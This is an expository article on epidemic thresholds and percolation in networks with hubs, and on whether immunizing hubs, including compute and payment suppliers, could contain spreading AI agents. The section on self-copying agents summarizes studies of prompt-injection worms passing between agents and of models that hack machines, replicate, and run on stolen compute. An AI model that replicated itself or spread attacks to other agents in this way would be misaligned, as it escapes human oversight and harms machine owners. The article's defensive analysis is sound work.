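# Targeted immunization of network hubs and whether compute and payment suppliers can play the same role against spreading AI agents

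## Epidemics on networks and the question about AI agents

Targeted immunization is a way to stop an epidemic on a network by protecting the members with the most connections first. It grew out of the mathematical theory of infectious disease, which physicists extended around 2000 to networks where a few members have far more connections than everyone else. On such a network, an infection can persist even if it rarely crosses any one connection, and protecting a few well-connected members can end an outbreak that protecting the same number at random would not. The theory was applied early on to computer viruses. It might now also apply to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans and carries out actions on a computer. In recent experiments, such agents have broken into other machines and started copies of themselves there.

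### Nodes, edges and hubs

A network consists of nodes and of edges, each of which joins two nodes. In a study of measles the nodes might be people, with an edge between any two who share a classroom. In a study of email viruses the nodes are computers, and an edge joins two whose owners write to each other. The degree of a node, written k, is the number of edges it has. The degree distribution P(k) is the fraction of all nodes that have degree k, and most of the theory rests on two averages taken from it, the mean degree and the mean of the squared degree:

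E[k] = Σ k P(k)

E[k²] = Σ k² P(k)

Squaring gives large degrees much more weight. A node of degree 100 contributes 50 times as much as a node of degree 2 to the average degree, and 2,500 times as much to the average squared degree.

A hub is a node whose degree is far above the mean. Some networks have no hubs. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2015), a long review of the field, starts from the classical random graph, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge, so degrees bunch around the mean. In many real networks, by contrast, the great majority of nodes have few edges and a small number have very many.

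### Two models of infection

*Epidemics on social networks* (Kuperman, 2013) traces the epidemic models now used on networks to Ronald Ross, the army doctor who worked out how mosquitoes carry malaria. Ross conjectured that malaria would disappear if the number of mosquitoes per person fell below a certain threshold, even if some mosquitoes survived. People in his model could catch malaria again after recovering, which makes it an early example of the SIS (susceptible–infected–susceptible) model. In 1927 Kermack and McKendrick published the other standard model, SIR (susceptible–infected–recovered, or removed), in which a node is immune or dead after one infection and can no longer catch or spread it.

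In both models, an infected node infects each susceptible neighbour at rate β and recovers at rate μ. The ratio λ = β/μ is the spreading rate. An SIS infection can settle into a steady state in which some fraction of nodes is always infected, as when owners clean their computers but never patch them. An SIR infection always dies out eventually, so the important measure is how many nodes it infects first.

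An outbreak can grow only if the reproduction number R, the average number of new infections that one infection causes, is above 1. Suppose every node has the same degree. An infected node stays infected for an average time 1/μ and sends the infection along each of its E[k] edges at rate β, so R = λE[k] while nearly all its neighbours are still healthy. The epidemic threshold is therefore λ = 1/E[k]. Even above the threshold, an outbreak isn't certain, because the first few infected nodes may all recover before they infect any others.

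In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani checked this formula by simulating SIS infections on networks of up to three million nodes whose degrees were all close to six. They measured a threshold of 0.164, compared with the predicted 0.167.

### Why the squared degree sets the threshold

The calculation changes when nodes have unequal degrees. The usual approach, called mean-field, replaces each node's particular neighbours with an average neighbour. It treats all nodes of the same degree as alike and assumes that a node's degree is independent of its neighbours' degrees.

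Let ρ_k be the fraction of nodes of degree k that are infected, and measure time so that the recovery rate is 1 and the infection rate along an edge is λ. Then

dρ_k/dt = −ρ_k + λ k (1 − ρ_k) Θ

The first term represents recovery and the second represents new infection. A healthy node of degree k can be infected through any of its k edges, and Θ is the probability that a given edge leads to an infected node.

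To find Θ, imagine picking an edge at random and following it to one end. A node with many edges sits at the end of many of them, so the chance of arriving at a node of degree k is proportional to k as well as to how common such nodes are. It equals kP(k)/E[k]. Therefore

Θ = Σ k P(k) ρ_k / E[k]

At the start of an outbreak hardly anyone is infected, so the factor (1 − ρ_k) is close to 1 and drops out of the first equation. Multiplying what remains by kP(k)/E[k] and adding up over all degrees gives a single equation for Θ:

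dΘ/dt = (λ E[k²]/E[k] − 1) Θ

The infection grows if the bracket is positive and dies out if it is negative. The threshold lies where the bracket is zero:

λ_c = E[k] / E[k²]

The square comes from two effects that multiply. A hub has more edges through which it can catch the infection, and once infected it has more edges through which it can pass it on. A node with fifty times the degree of another is about fifty times as likely to be infected early in the outbreak and infects about fifty times as many others. E[k²]/E[k] is also the mean degree of the node at the end of a random edge. This average determines the threshold because the infection travels along edges, and hubs pull it well above E[k]. If all degrees are equal, the two averages are the same and the threshold is again 1/E[k].

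The SIR model gives nearly the same threshold when E[k²] is large. In this model, an infected node cannot pass the infection back to the neighbour it came from, which leaves it one fewer edge for spreading the infection. For networks with few short loops, Pastor-Satorras and colleagues give the exact SIR threshold as E[k]/(E[k²] − 2E[k]).

### Networks where the threshold tends to zero

In some networks the degree distribution approximately follows a power law, P(k) ∝ k^(−γ). The exponent γ determines how quickly high degrees become rare. With γ = 2.5, for example, nodes of degree 200 are about one-sixth as common as nodes of degree 100. When γ is between 2 and 3, E[k] approaches a finite value as the network grows, but E[k²] increases without limit as larger hubs appear, because it is a sum of terms proportional to k^(2−γ), which shrink too slowly for the sum to converge. Since E[k] is the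 numerator of λ_c and E[k²] is in the denominator, the threshold tends to zero.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani reached this result while trying to explain computer viruses. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* analysed incident reports on 814 viruses from February 1996 to March 2000. Viruses of the most persistent types typically survived for about 14 months while infecting only a tiny share of computers, even though anti-virus software was usually available within days or weeks of the first report. Under the older theory, which had a fixed threshold, this could happen only if every such virus had a spreading rate just above the threshold. Simulations on power-law networks of up to 8.5 million nodes showed no threshold, and at low spreading rates the infection persisted in very few nodes, so the pattern could be explained without that coincidence.

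Under their approximate formula, an infection with λ = 0.05 persists in about 0.25% of nodes in a network with exponent 3 and a minimum degree of 3 (a mean of 6). If every node had degree 6, the same infection would be far below the threshold of 0.167 and would die out. So without a threshold, weak infections survive, but they may persist in only a small fraction of nodes.

Real networks are finite, and their hubs can have only so many connections. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues show that a ceiling on degree restores a positive threshold, though often a very low one. With an exponent of 2.5, raising the ceiling a hundredfold cuts the threshold by a factor of ten. A calculation that assumes equal degrees can overestimate the true threshold by a factor of ten or more. Researchers dispute how closely real computer networks follow a power law, but the argument holds whenever E[k²] is large.

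A known weakness of the mean-field formula is that it treats the network as if its edges were constantly being reshuffled. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, presented evidence that on networks with fixed edges the SIS threshold can tend to zero even for exponents above 3, where the formula gives a positive value. In that range the largest hubs can keep an infection alive in their own neighbourhoods. Hubs in the SIS model therefore matter more than the formula implies, which favours protecting them. The SIR model shows no such discrepancy.

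### An example network of 1,000 nodes

A small network is enough to see the effect without any power law. Take 1,000 nodes, of which 990 have degree 2 and 10 have degree 100, and join them at random. Then

E[k] = (990 × 2 + 10 × 100) / 1,000 = 2.98

E[k²] = (990 × 4 + 10 × 10,000) / 1,000 = 103.96

λ_c = 2.98 / 103.96 = 0.029

If the same edges were spread equally across all nodes, the threshold would be 1/2.98, or about 0.34. Ten nodes in a thousand lower it by a factor of nearly twelve. They hold a third of all edge ends and account for 96% of E[k²]. Almost every node has degree 2, but the node at the end of a random edge has an average degree of about 35.

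The threshold of 0.029 assumes that two nodes can share several edges, because joining edge ends at random puts about 3.4 edges between each pair of hubs. If each pair could share only one edge, the hubs would have fewer ways to reinfect each other and the threshold would rise to roughly 0.07, which is still only a fifth of the equal-degree value.

### From computer viruses to self-copying agents

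Researchers have begun to apply the same models to AI agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that passes from one language-model agent to the next, and projects its spread with an SIS model. The projection gives each compromised agent five contacts per cycle, uses attack success rates of 40% to 84% depending on the underlying model, and assumes that 5% of compromised agents recover in each cycle. The resulting ratio of infection to recovery is between 21 and 32, above the threshold of 1. The projection gives every agent the same number of contacts, so the modeled network has no hubs.

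*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports a pattern closer to hubs. Its infection spreads through material that agents share and read. Among the agents infected by step 30 of a run, 43% infected no one else, while the top fifth caused 62% of the onward infections. The paper suggests screening what the most widely read agents share, which applies the idea of targeting hubs to agents. The 62% probably overstates the gain from screening, because the heavy spreaders were ranked after the fact and a defender would have to identify them beforehand.

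In both of those cases the agents already exist and the attack takes them over. A self-copying agent instead starts further working copies of itself, or of another model, on machines it has obtained. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) gives the condition for such a population to grow. Suppose each agent's attempt to add others succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of the existing agents disappears in the time an attempt takes. If the agents work independently, their number rises only when κq is greater than μ. The paper calls this a toy theory and makes no numerical forecast from it. The condition has the same form as the epidemic threshold, with additions on one side and losses on the other. A defender could work against growth by making machines harder to obtain, which lowers q.

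An AI agent has to pay for the machines it runs on unless it steals them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) puts the rental price of the graphics processors (GPUs) for one working copy at $1–2 an hour for a smaller open model and $5–8 for a larger one, or roughly $700 to $5,800 a month if the copy runs around the clock. The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) uses stolen computing power instead. It runs freely downloadable models on the machines it compromises, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing and no AI company can refuse it service.

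An agent that rents computing power has few large sellers to choose from. According to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), Amazon Web Services took 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft Azure 19% and Google Cloud 16%. Together they took 61% of a market worth $167.7 billion that quarter, although the figures cover every kind of cloud infrastructure and are little help in identifying who rents GPUs to a stranger with a new account. Ordinary online payment also runs largely over a few card networks. Because a few firms supply much of the machines and money that a self-copying agent needs if it pays for its own computing, the hub result raises the question of whether protecting those firms would affect a population of such agents as immunizing hubs affects an epidemic.

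## What happens to a network when its hubs are removed

In the epidemic models, immunizing a node has the same effect as deleting it, because the infection can no longer enter or leave it. Researchers can therefore study immunization by deleting nodes and checking whether the rest of the network stays connected, which is the subject of percolation theory.

A component is a group of nodes that can all reach one another along edges. A giant component contains a fixed share of all nodes however large the network grows. Once a network has lost its giant component, only small components remain, with no path between them. Real networks have a fixed size, so researchers must choose how small the largest component has to be before they count the network as broken up. Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, found no agreed cutoff. The work they review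 uses values from 1% to 80% of the original size.

### Random failure and attack by degree

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 edges. One was a classical random graph. They grew the other by adding nodes one at a time, with each new node more likely to attach to nodes that already had many edges, which produces a power-law degree distribution with exponent 3. They then deleted nodes, either at random or in descending order of degree, and measured the average shortest path between nodes and the size of the largest component.

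Deleting a random 5% of the nodes in the power-law network left the average path length unchanged, while deleting the most connected 5% doubled it. Deleting the most connected nodes first broke the network into small pieces once 18% of all nodes were gone. Random deletion caused no such break, and the largest component shrank gradually as single nodes dropped off, because a random choice nearly always picks a node with few edges, and few paths run through such a node.

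Two real networks behaved the same way. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each a separately run network such as an internet provider's, deleting 2.5% of the nodes at random did not change path length. Deleting the most connected 2.5% more than tripled it, and deleting about 3% in this way broke the map into disconnected pieces. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke up when the most connected 6.7% were deleted.

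### When a giant component exists

These results came from simulation. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived a condition that explains them, and afterwards learned that the mathematicians Molloy and Reed had published it in 1995. Suppose one explores a randomly joined network by following edges outward from some node. On average, the node at the end of an edge has E[k²]/E[k] − 1 edges leading onward, not counting the one just followed. The exploration can continue indefinitely only if this number is above 1, so a giant component exists when

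E[k²]/E[k] > 2

The argument assumes that the network has few short loops, so that onward edges lead to new nodes.

Random removal is easy to add. If a fraction f of the nodes disappears, each onward edge still leads to a surviving node with probability 1 − f. The giant component vanishes when (1 − f)(E[k²]/E[k] − 1) falls to 1, which gives the critical fraction

f_c = 1 − 1/(E[k²]/E[k] − 1)

For a power law with an exponent of 3 or less, E[k²]/E[k] increases without limit as the network grows, so f_c approaches 100%. Cohen and colleagues put the largest degree at about 10,000 in a network of a million nodes with an exponent of 2.5, which was the usual estimate for the Internet. The ratio is then about 100, so breaking up the network would require removing about 99% of its nodes at random.

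That figure became well known, but it depends heavily on the largest hubs. In *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, Link, LaViolette and colleagues simulated networks of a million nodes with the same exponent and found that the giant component disappeared once about 90% of nodes had failed. Their method of assigning degrees limits the largest hub to about 220 edges, and with that limit the formula also gives 90%. They point out that a giant component can survive and still be small. In their simulations, it held 60% of the nodes at the start but only about a quarter of the remaining nodes once half had failed.

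### The critical fraction under attack

Removing hubs lowers the highest degree in the network and takes edges away from the nodes that remain. *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2001) treats these two effects separately. In a randomly joined network, the chance that a surviving node loses a given edge equals the removed nodes' share of all edge ends. With a degree exponent of 2.5, this share is roughly the cube root of the fraction of nodes removed, so deleting the top 1% of nodes destroys about 22% of the edge ends. The paper found that removing a small fraction of nodes in this way is enough to break up the network for every exponent above 2, including the range where random removal hardly ever succeeds.

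Callaway, Newman and colleagues (2000), in *Network robustness and fragility*, solved the problem exactly for any degree distribution and any rule of removal that depends on degree. Let q_k be the probability that a node of degree k survives. A giant component exists when

Σ k(k − 1) q_k P(k) > E[k]

Setting q_k to 1 − f for every node gives the formula for random removal. Setting q_k to 0 above some degree and to 1 below it describes an attack on the hubs. A node of degree k counts in proportion to k(k − 1), so one node of degree 100 counts as much as 4,950 nodes of degree 2.

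For an exponent of 2.7, Callaway and colleagues found that removing the 1% of nodes with the most edges destroys the giant component. Other researchers had called such networks robust, because the web stays connected even after the removal of every page above a surprisingly low degree. Both descriptions are correct. The attack has to remove every node with more than about ten edges, but those nodes make up only 1% of the total.

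The earlier estimate by Cohen and colleagues is too high because they treated degree as a continuous quantity. Dorogovtsev and Mendes (2001), in *Comment on "Breakdown of the Internet under Intentional Attack"*, redid the calculation with whole-number degrees and got a result that agrees with the exact solution. For an exponent of 2.5, the critical fraction drops from 5.6% to 1.8%. The continuous version undercounts nodes with a single edge, which do not connect other nodes to each other.

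The exact condition also casts doubt on one of the simulation results. Albert and colleagues report that their classical random graph breaks up when 28% of nodes are removed, either at random or by degree. For a random graph with a mean degree of 4, theory gives 75% for random removal and about 36% for removal by degree, so targeting helps somewhat even in a network without hubs. Their main finding, the contrast between random failure and attack in power-law networks, doesn't depend on the 28% figure.

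All these formulas describe the average over randomly connected networks with a given degree distribution. A particular network may have clusters or bottlenecks that cannot be inferred from its degrees. According to Artime and colleagues, methods that use the network's map of connections often predict the breaking point better. Degree is also only a rough guide to which nodes are best to remove. Finding by brute force the smallest set whose removal would break up the network would mean testing about 10^15 combinations for 50 nodes.

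### The example network again

In the example network of 990 nodes with degree 2 and 10 hubs with degree 100, E[k²]/E[k] is 34.9, so

f_c = 1 − 1/33.9 = 0.97

Random removal requires taking out about 97% of the nodes. That would leave only 30 nodes in a network of 1,000, so the figure applies to a much larger network with the same degree distribution.

The 10 hubs are 1% of the nodes but hold a third of all edge ends. If they are removed instead, each remaining node loses each of its two edges with probability 0.336. The mean degree of the remaining nodes falls to 1.33 and their mean squared degree to 2.21. The ratio of mean squared degree to mean degree is now 1.66, below 2, so the giant component is gone, leaving about 330 chains with an average length of three nodes.

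Leaving even one hub in place changes the result considerably. With nine hubs removed, the ratio is still about 5.0, and the last hub connects a component of roughly 190 nodes, almost a fifth of the network. In a larger network with the same proportions, an attacker would have to remove about 99% of the hubs to destroy the giant component. *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* reports a similar effect in simulations on an Internet map of 6,470 nodes, where an attack that missed only the biggest hub, which has 1,458 edges, was far less effective.

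### Why percolation describes an epidemic

The link between percolation and disease is closest for the SIR model, in which each node can catch the infection only once. Newman (2002), in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, defines the transmissibility T as the probability that an infected node passes the infection to a given susceptible neighbour before it recovers. If we decide in advance whether the infection would cross each edge, and erase the edges it would not cross, the outbreak eventually reaches every node in the component that contains the first case. A large epidemic is possible only if the remaining edges form a giant component.

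An infected node has on average E[k²]/E[k] − 1 edges leading onward, and each transmits with probability T, so early in the outbreak

R = T (E[k²]/E[k] − 1)

Setting R to 1 gives the critical transmissibility, T_c = E[k]/(E[k²] − E[k]). If nodes recover at a constant rate, T equals λ/(1 + λ), and this condition is equivalent to the SIR threshold λ = E[k]/(E[k²] − 2E[k]). Newman compared the theory with simulated outbreaks on networks of 100,000 nodes. In one case, the theory predicted a critical transmissibility of 0.329 and the simulations gave 0.32. A model without a network, in which infected people passed the disease to the same average number of others, gave 0.558.

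An immunized node acts like a missing one, so an outbreak stays within one component of the remaining network. In the example, R is 33.9T before any hub is immunized, and an infection needs a transmissibility T of only 3% to spread widely. Immunizing nine hubs raises that threshold to 25%, which would stop many infections even though a component survives around the tenth hub. With all ten immunized, R is 0.66T. Even an infection that crossed every edge it met would die out after reaching one short chain of nodes, or a few chains if it started in several places. An SIS infection can reinfect nodes, so its threshold needs a separate calculation, but it can't cross between components either.

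Erasing edges independently isn't quite right if some nodes stay infectious for longer than others. Kenah and Robins (2007), in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, give the example of a population in which everyone has two contacts, and half of those infected recover at once while the other half stay infectious indefinitely. The probability that a first case infects nobody is then one half. Erasing edges independently would give one quarter, because it treats infection of each contact as a separate chance, even though someone who recovers at once infects neither. Newman's method therefore gets the probability of a large epidemic wrong in such cases, but Kenah and Robins show that it still gives the correct threshold and final size, which are the results that the argument for immunizing hubs relies on.

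### When the network is worth keeping

The same mathematics describes a weakness in any network that people want to preserve. Albert and colleagues thought this weakness was good news for drug designers, who want to disable a bacterium's chemical network, and bad news for the Internet, where an attacker could choose the hubs. Food webs have the same weakness. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* gives a critical fraction of about 95% when species are lost at random and about 20% when the most connected species go first.

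Immunization avoids this conflict when it can block the infection without cutting the node's other connections. A patched mail server no longer passes on a virus but still delivers mail. Percolation models cannot represent this difference because their nodes have only one kind of edge. The difference matters for a cloud provider or payment processor, because shutting one down would cut off all its ordinary customers along with any AI agents using it.

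## How immunizing the most connected nodes restores the threshold

Removing hubs until the network breaks into small, disconnected pieces stops every infection, however contagious. A less contagious infection dies out after fewer removals, while most of the network is still connected. The number of nodes to immunize therefore depends on the spreading rate λ, and the mean-field equations give that number for both random and targeted immunization.

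### Random immunization

Suppose a defender immunizes a fraction g of the nodes, chosen at random. Each edge from an infected node now leads to an unprotected node with probability 1 − g, which lowers the effective spreading rate from λ to λ(1 − g). The infection dies out once this rate falls below the threshold λ_c, so the defender has to immunize at least

g_c = 1 − λ_c/λ

When nodes are immunized at random, stopping an infection that spreads at twice the threshold rate, λ_c, requires immunizing half of all nodes, and stopping one at a hundred times that rate requires immunizing 99%. In a network where hubs push λ_c close to zero, even a weak infection may be many times above the threshold.

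In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated SIS infections with λ = 0.25 on two kinds of network, both with a mean degree of 6. The first was a Watts–Strogatz network, which they built by randomly rewiring the edges of a ring, so all nodes had similar degrees. The infection died out when about 38.5% of nodes were immune, compared with the 36% given by the formula. The second was a power-law network with exponent 3, grown using the same method as Albert and colleagues. There the infection declined slowly as they immunized more nodes, and in large enough networks it persisted even with half of all nodes immune.

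Their formulas put the threshold of such a network at about 0.05 if it has a million nodes, so random immunization would have to cover about 80% of them to eradicate the infection. Immunizing fewer still reduces the number of infections. By their approximation, immunizing 75% of nodes leaves only about 1% of the others infected at any time. In *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani say the infection persists because random immunization is no more likely to reach a hub than a node with few edges, which is relatively safe anyway.

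### The calculation for targeted immunization

Now suppose the defender immunizes every node whose degree is above some cutoff k_t. The fraction of nodes immunized, g, and the fraction of all edge ends that belong to them, p, are

g = Σ P(k), summed over k > k_t

p = Σ k P(k) / E[k], summed over k > k_t

As in an attack on the hubs, the remaining nodes also lose each of their edges with probability p. A node that had q edges keeps q(1 − p) of them on average, and the mean square of the number it keeps is q²(1 − p)² + qp(1 − p). Averaging these two expressions over the remaining nodes gives the new E[k] and E[k²], and the infection is at its threshold when their ratio equals 1/λ:

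(E[k²]_t / E[k]_t)(1 − p) + p = 1/λ

The subscript t means that the averages include only nodes with degree up to k_t, before they lose any edges.

For a power law with exponent 3, the sums are easy if one treats degree as a continuous quantity. Let m be the minimum degree, so that P(k) = 2m²/k³ and E[k] = 2m. Then g = (m/k_t)² and p = m/k_t = √g, and the condition becomes

(m/2) ln(1/g) + √g = 1/λ

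If g is small, the √g term matters little. Dropping it gives the result of Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani:

g_c ≈ exp(−2/(mλ))

With m = 3, stopping an infection with λ = 0.1 requires immunizing only the most connected 0.13% of nodes. At λ = 0.25 it requires immunizing 7%, or every node with more than about 11 edges. The advantage over random immunization shrinks as the infection becomes more contagious. At λ = 0.5, where √g is no longer negligible, targeted immunization must cover more than a third of all nodes.

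In Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's simulations with m = 3 and λ = 0.25, the infection disappeared once about 16% of nodes were immunized, over twice the 7% that the formula gives. They do not explain the difference. The dropped term explains a little of it, since the full equation gives just over 8%. Using whole-number degrees doesn't help, as it gives slightly under 8%. The assumption of random wiring is probably not the main cause either. The exact percolation condition also assumes random wiring, yet it gives 17% for the power-law network that Albert and colleagues broke up by deleting 18% of its nodes.

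That leaves the mean-field treatment of the infection itself, which ignores that neighbours joined by fixed edges can keep reinfecting each other. The simulated figure is also uncertain, because it comes from extending a straight line from the last part of the curve of infections against g. Even so, 16% is a fifth of what random immunization would need in a million-node network. In the Watts–Strogatz network, targeting worked no better than random choice.

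The same paper considers a less strict policy that immunizes a node of degree k with probability 1 − 1/(λk) if k is above 1/λ, and leaves the other nodes alone. Above 1/λ, a node's smaller chance of being unprotected exactly offsets its larger number of edges. For exponent 3, this policy immunizes a fraction (mλ)²/3 of all nodes, or 19% in the case above. That is more nodes than immunizing strictly from the highest degree down, but the policy doesn't need to protect every hub. With λ = 0.25, it leaves a node of degree 100 unprotected 4% of the time.

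### The example network with its hubs immunized

In the example network, immunizing the 10 hubs, which make up 1% of the nodes, lowers E[k²]/E[k] from 34.9 to 1.66. The threshold is the reciprocal of this ratio, so it rises about twentyfold, from 0.029 to 0.60. This ends an epidemic with λ = 0.3, whereas random immunization would need to cover 1 − 0.029/0.3, or about 90%, of nodes. The 0.60 figure probably understates the protection, because removing the hubs leaves only short chains of nodes, where an infection soon dies out at any realistic spreading rate.

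Most of the increase in the threshold comes from immunizing the last few hubs. Immunizing five hubs raises it only to 0.055, and immunizing nine raises it to 0.20. An infection with λ = 0.3 could persist in either case.

### Curing hubs faster than other nodes

A defender without a map of the network will miss some hubs and mistake some ordinary nodes for hubs. In *Halting viruses in scale-free networks*, Dezső and Barabási asked whether a policy that only favours hubs would still restore a threshold. In their model, cured nodes can be reinfected, and an infected node of degree k recovers at a rate proportional to k^α. When α = 0, the policy ignores degree, and a larger α means it finds hubs more reliably.

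The mean-field equation changes only in its recovery term:

dρ_k/dt = −k^α ρ_k + λ k (1 − ρ_k) Θ

Here λ is the infection rate along one edge divided by the cure rate of a node of degree 1. Near the threshold very few nodes are infected, so in a steady state ρ_k is approximately λ k^(1−α) Θ. Substituting this into the definition of Θ gives

λ_c = E[k] / E[k^(2−α)]

The square in the original formula has become a smaller power, because hubs still catch and spread the infection more than other nodes but now stay infected for less time. For exponent 3 the threshold works out as

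λ_c = α m^(α−1)

This threshold is above zero for any positive α. With m = 3, it is 0.11 at α = 0.25, 0.29 at α = 0.5 and 1 at α = 1. Simulations on networks of 10,000 nodes agreed closely with the formula. Dezső and Barabási also counted the cures that each policy used. At λ = 0.75, a policy that ignored degree used 0.43 cures per node in each time step. The number fell rapidly as α rose, because fewer nodes were infected.

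The claim that any bias towards hubs is enough holds only for networks with an exponent of 3 or above. For smaller exponents, E[k^(2−α)] stays finite as the network grows only if α is greater than 3 minus the exponent. A network with an exponent of 2.5 needs α above 0.5, and one with an exponent of 2.2, a common estimate for maps of the Internet, needs α above 0.8. Weaker targeting than this still raises the threshold of a finite network, but the threshold keeps falling as the network grows.

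The model also has no limit on curing capacity. Raising α speeds up recovery at hubs without slowing it elsewhere, so part of the improvement comes from more curing rather than better targeting. *Optimal Allocation of Resources for Suppressing Epidemic Spreading on Networks* (2017) holds the average cure rate fixed and proves that the best policy is to cure each node in proportion to its degree, which gives a threshold of 1/E[k]. For m = 3 that is 0.167 instead of 1. A network where every node has the same degree has this same threshold, so the best use of a fixed capacity cancels the effect of the hubs but raises the threshold no higher.

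Applying the same limit to the exponent-3 network gives a threshold of α(2 − α)/(2m), which is highest at α = 1. Imperfect targeting at α = 0.5 still achieves three-quarters of that maximum. Above α = 1 the threshold falls, because the policy takes too much curing away from ordinary nodes. This contradicts Dezső and Barabási's conclusion that more bias is always better.

In *How to distribute antidote to control epidemics*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2008) analysed curing nodes in proportion to their degree, without the mean-field approximation. According to the summary of their results in *Awareness and Movement vs. the Spread of Epidemics* (2011), the total curing capacity required grows in proportion to the number of nodes, provided the average degree stays bounded. On expander graphs, which have no bottlenecks between their parts, favouring high-degree nodes reduces the requirement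 by at most a constant factor. A small fixed stock of cures for the hubs would therefore not protect a network that keeps growing.

Prioritizing hubs can stop being the best policy once an infection is established. *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019) describes a mean-field analysis in which, for a strong infection, the number of infected nodes is lowest when low-degree nodes get more curing resources than hubs. This is presumably because a hub with many infected neighbours is reinfected almost as soon as it recovers.

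Dezső and Barabási also model imperfect targeting in a way that rather favours the defender. Every node of a given degree gets the same cure rate, and that rate rises without limit as degree increases, so the policy never misses a large hub altogether. Protection that leaves even a small, fixed chance of infection works much less well, and *Epidemic spreading with immunization rate on complex networks* (2011) finds targeted immunization ineffective unless every targeted hub becomes fully immune.

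### Tests on real communication networks

Real networks have clusters and correlations that these formulas ignore. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani repeated their simulations on an Internet map with 6,313 nodes and 12,362 edges, again with λ = 0.25. Immunizing a random 25% of the nodes cut the number of infections by less than half, but immunizing a very small fraction eliminated the infection when those nodes were the most connected. They thought the Internet would need a global organization to secure its most important routers and domains, but couldn't see how one would operate in a network that nobody had planned.

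In *Immunization of Real Complex Communication Networks*, Gómez-Gardeñes, Echenique and Moreno simulated SIR infections on the file-sharing network Gnutella and on two maps of the Internet, one with a node for each separately run network and the other with a node for each router. All three had a mean degree of about 3 and a power-law exponent of about 2.2. The paper cites earlier work that found random immunization had to cover as much as 80% of nodes to restore a threshold in a power-law network.

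Their own method needs only local information. It goes through the nodes one by one and, for each, immunizes the most connected node within d edges, unless a node within that distance is already immune. For each value of d, they compared this method with alternatives that immunized the same number of nodes. Targeted immunization left the fewest nodes infected and random immunization the most. The local method came second, ahead of immunizing random neighbours of random nodes, even though at most 50% of the nodes it chose on the map of separately run networks, and up to 70% on the router map, were also on the targeted list. A defender can therefore get much of the benefit of targeting without identifying all of the most connected nodes.

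Targeting by degree worked less well on the router map, where hubs tend to connect to other hubs. Immunizing several hubs in the same cluster cuts fewer paths to the rest of the network than immunizing hubs that are spread out. On the other map, the hubs are scattered among nodes with few edges, so each immunized hub protects a different part of the network.

Email viruses spread over a different kind of network, in which an edge leads from one user to another if the first has the second's address. Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, reconstructed one from the address books of 16,881 active users at a university. They assumed the worst case, in which a virus infects everyone it reaches, and found that an outbreak could infect about 54% of the users. Removing users at random reduced this only slowly. Removing those with the largest address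 books made the largest possible outbreak negligible once about 10% of all users were gone, though that was more than a third of the users who had an address book. The network's degree distribution fell off much faster than a power law, so targeting can work without one.

Address books may understate how unequally users are connected. In *Modeling and Simulation Study of the Propagation and Defense of Internet Email Worm*, Zou, Towsley and Gong point out that a computer holding the address of a mailing list can reach everyone on the list, and the largest Yahoo mailing groups they examined had more than 100,000 members. They compared a power-law network with a random graph, each with 100,000 nodes and a mean degree of 8. Breaking up the power-law network required removing the most connected 29% of nodes, compared with 68% for the random graph. Immunizing only the top 5% of nodes in the power-law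 network also helped. It left 97.5% of the remaining nodes connected but removed 55.5% of all edges, so a worm had fewer and longer routes to its next victim.

The network through which malicious software spreads can matter more than which nodes a defender immunizes. In *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues compared four networks that such software had used. For the address-book network, they repeated the 10% figure and judged it probably too high to be practical. For a network of people in a large corporate department who had recently exchanged email, they calculated that a defender would have to immunize 87%. Targeting would fail entirely on a network of shared administrator accounts and on the ordinary Internet protocol, under which nearly every machine inside a company can contact every other.

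Virus writers partly decide which of these networks their viruses use. A virus that searches the whole computer for addresses spreads over a denser network than one that reads address books. Balthrop and colleagues expected that if targeted immunization began to work, virus writers would change their programs to spread over a network without hubs.

They recommended limiting how quickly each computer can contact new machines. The Nimda worm tried to infect about 400 new web servers a second, while normal use rarely involves more than one. A limit of one per second would have slowed the worm by a factor of 400 with almost no effect on ordinary users. Such a limit also weakens the hubs, because a node with many edges can't use them all at once. In *Epidemic spreading and immunization with identical infectivity*, Yang, Ren and colleagues modeled the extreme case, in which every infected node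 makes the same number of contacts, A, in each time step. The threshold is then 1/A, even in a power-law network. Targeted immunization still works best in their model, but random immunization works much better than in the standard one.

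## Finding hubs without a map: acquaintance immunization

To immunize the hubs first, a defender needs a list of every node's degree, and for most networks nobody has one. In *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (2003), Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham proposed a method that works without this list. The defender picks a node at random, then picks one of its neighbours at random and immunizes the neighbour. The first node stays unprotected unless it is later picked as another node's neighbour. They called this acquaintance immunization because in a human population it means asking random people to name someone they know and vaccinating the person named.

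### Why a random neighbour is often a hub

As in the threshold calculation, a neighbour in a randomly joined network has degree k with probability kP(k)/E[k]. Its mean degree, E[k²]/E[k], can also be written as

E[k] + σ²/E[k]

where σ² is the variance of the degrees. Unless all nodes have the same degree, this is larger than E[k]. The sociologist Scott Feld published the result in 1991 as an explanation of why people's friends have on average more friends than they do, and it is now called the friendship paradox.

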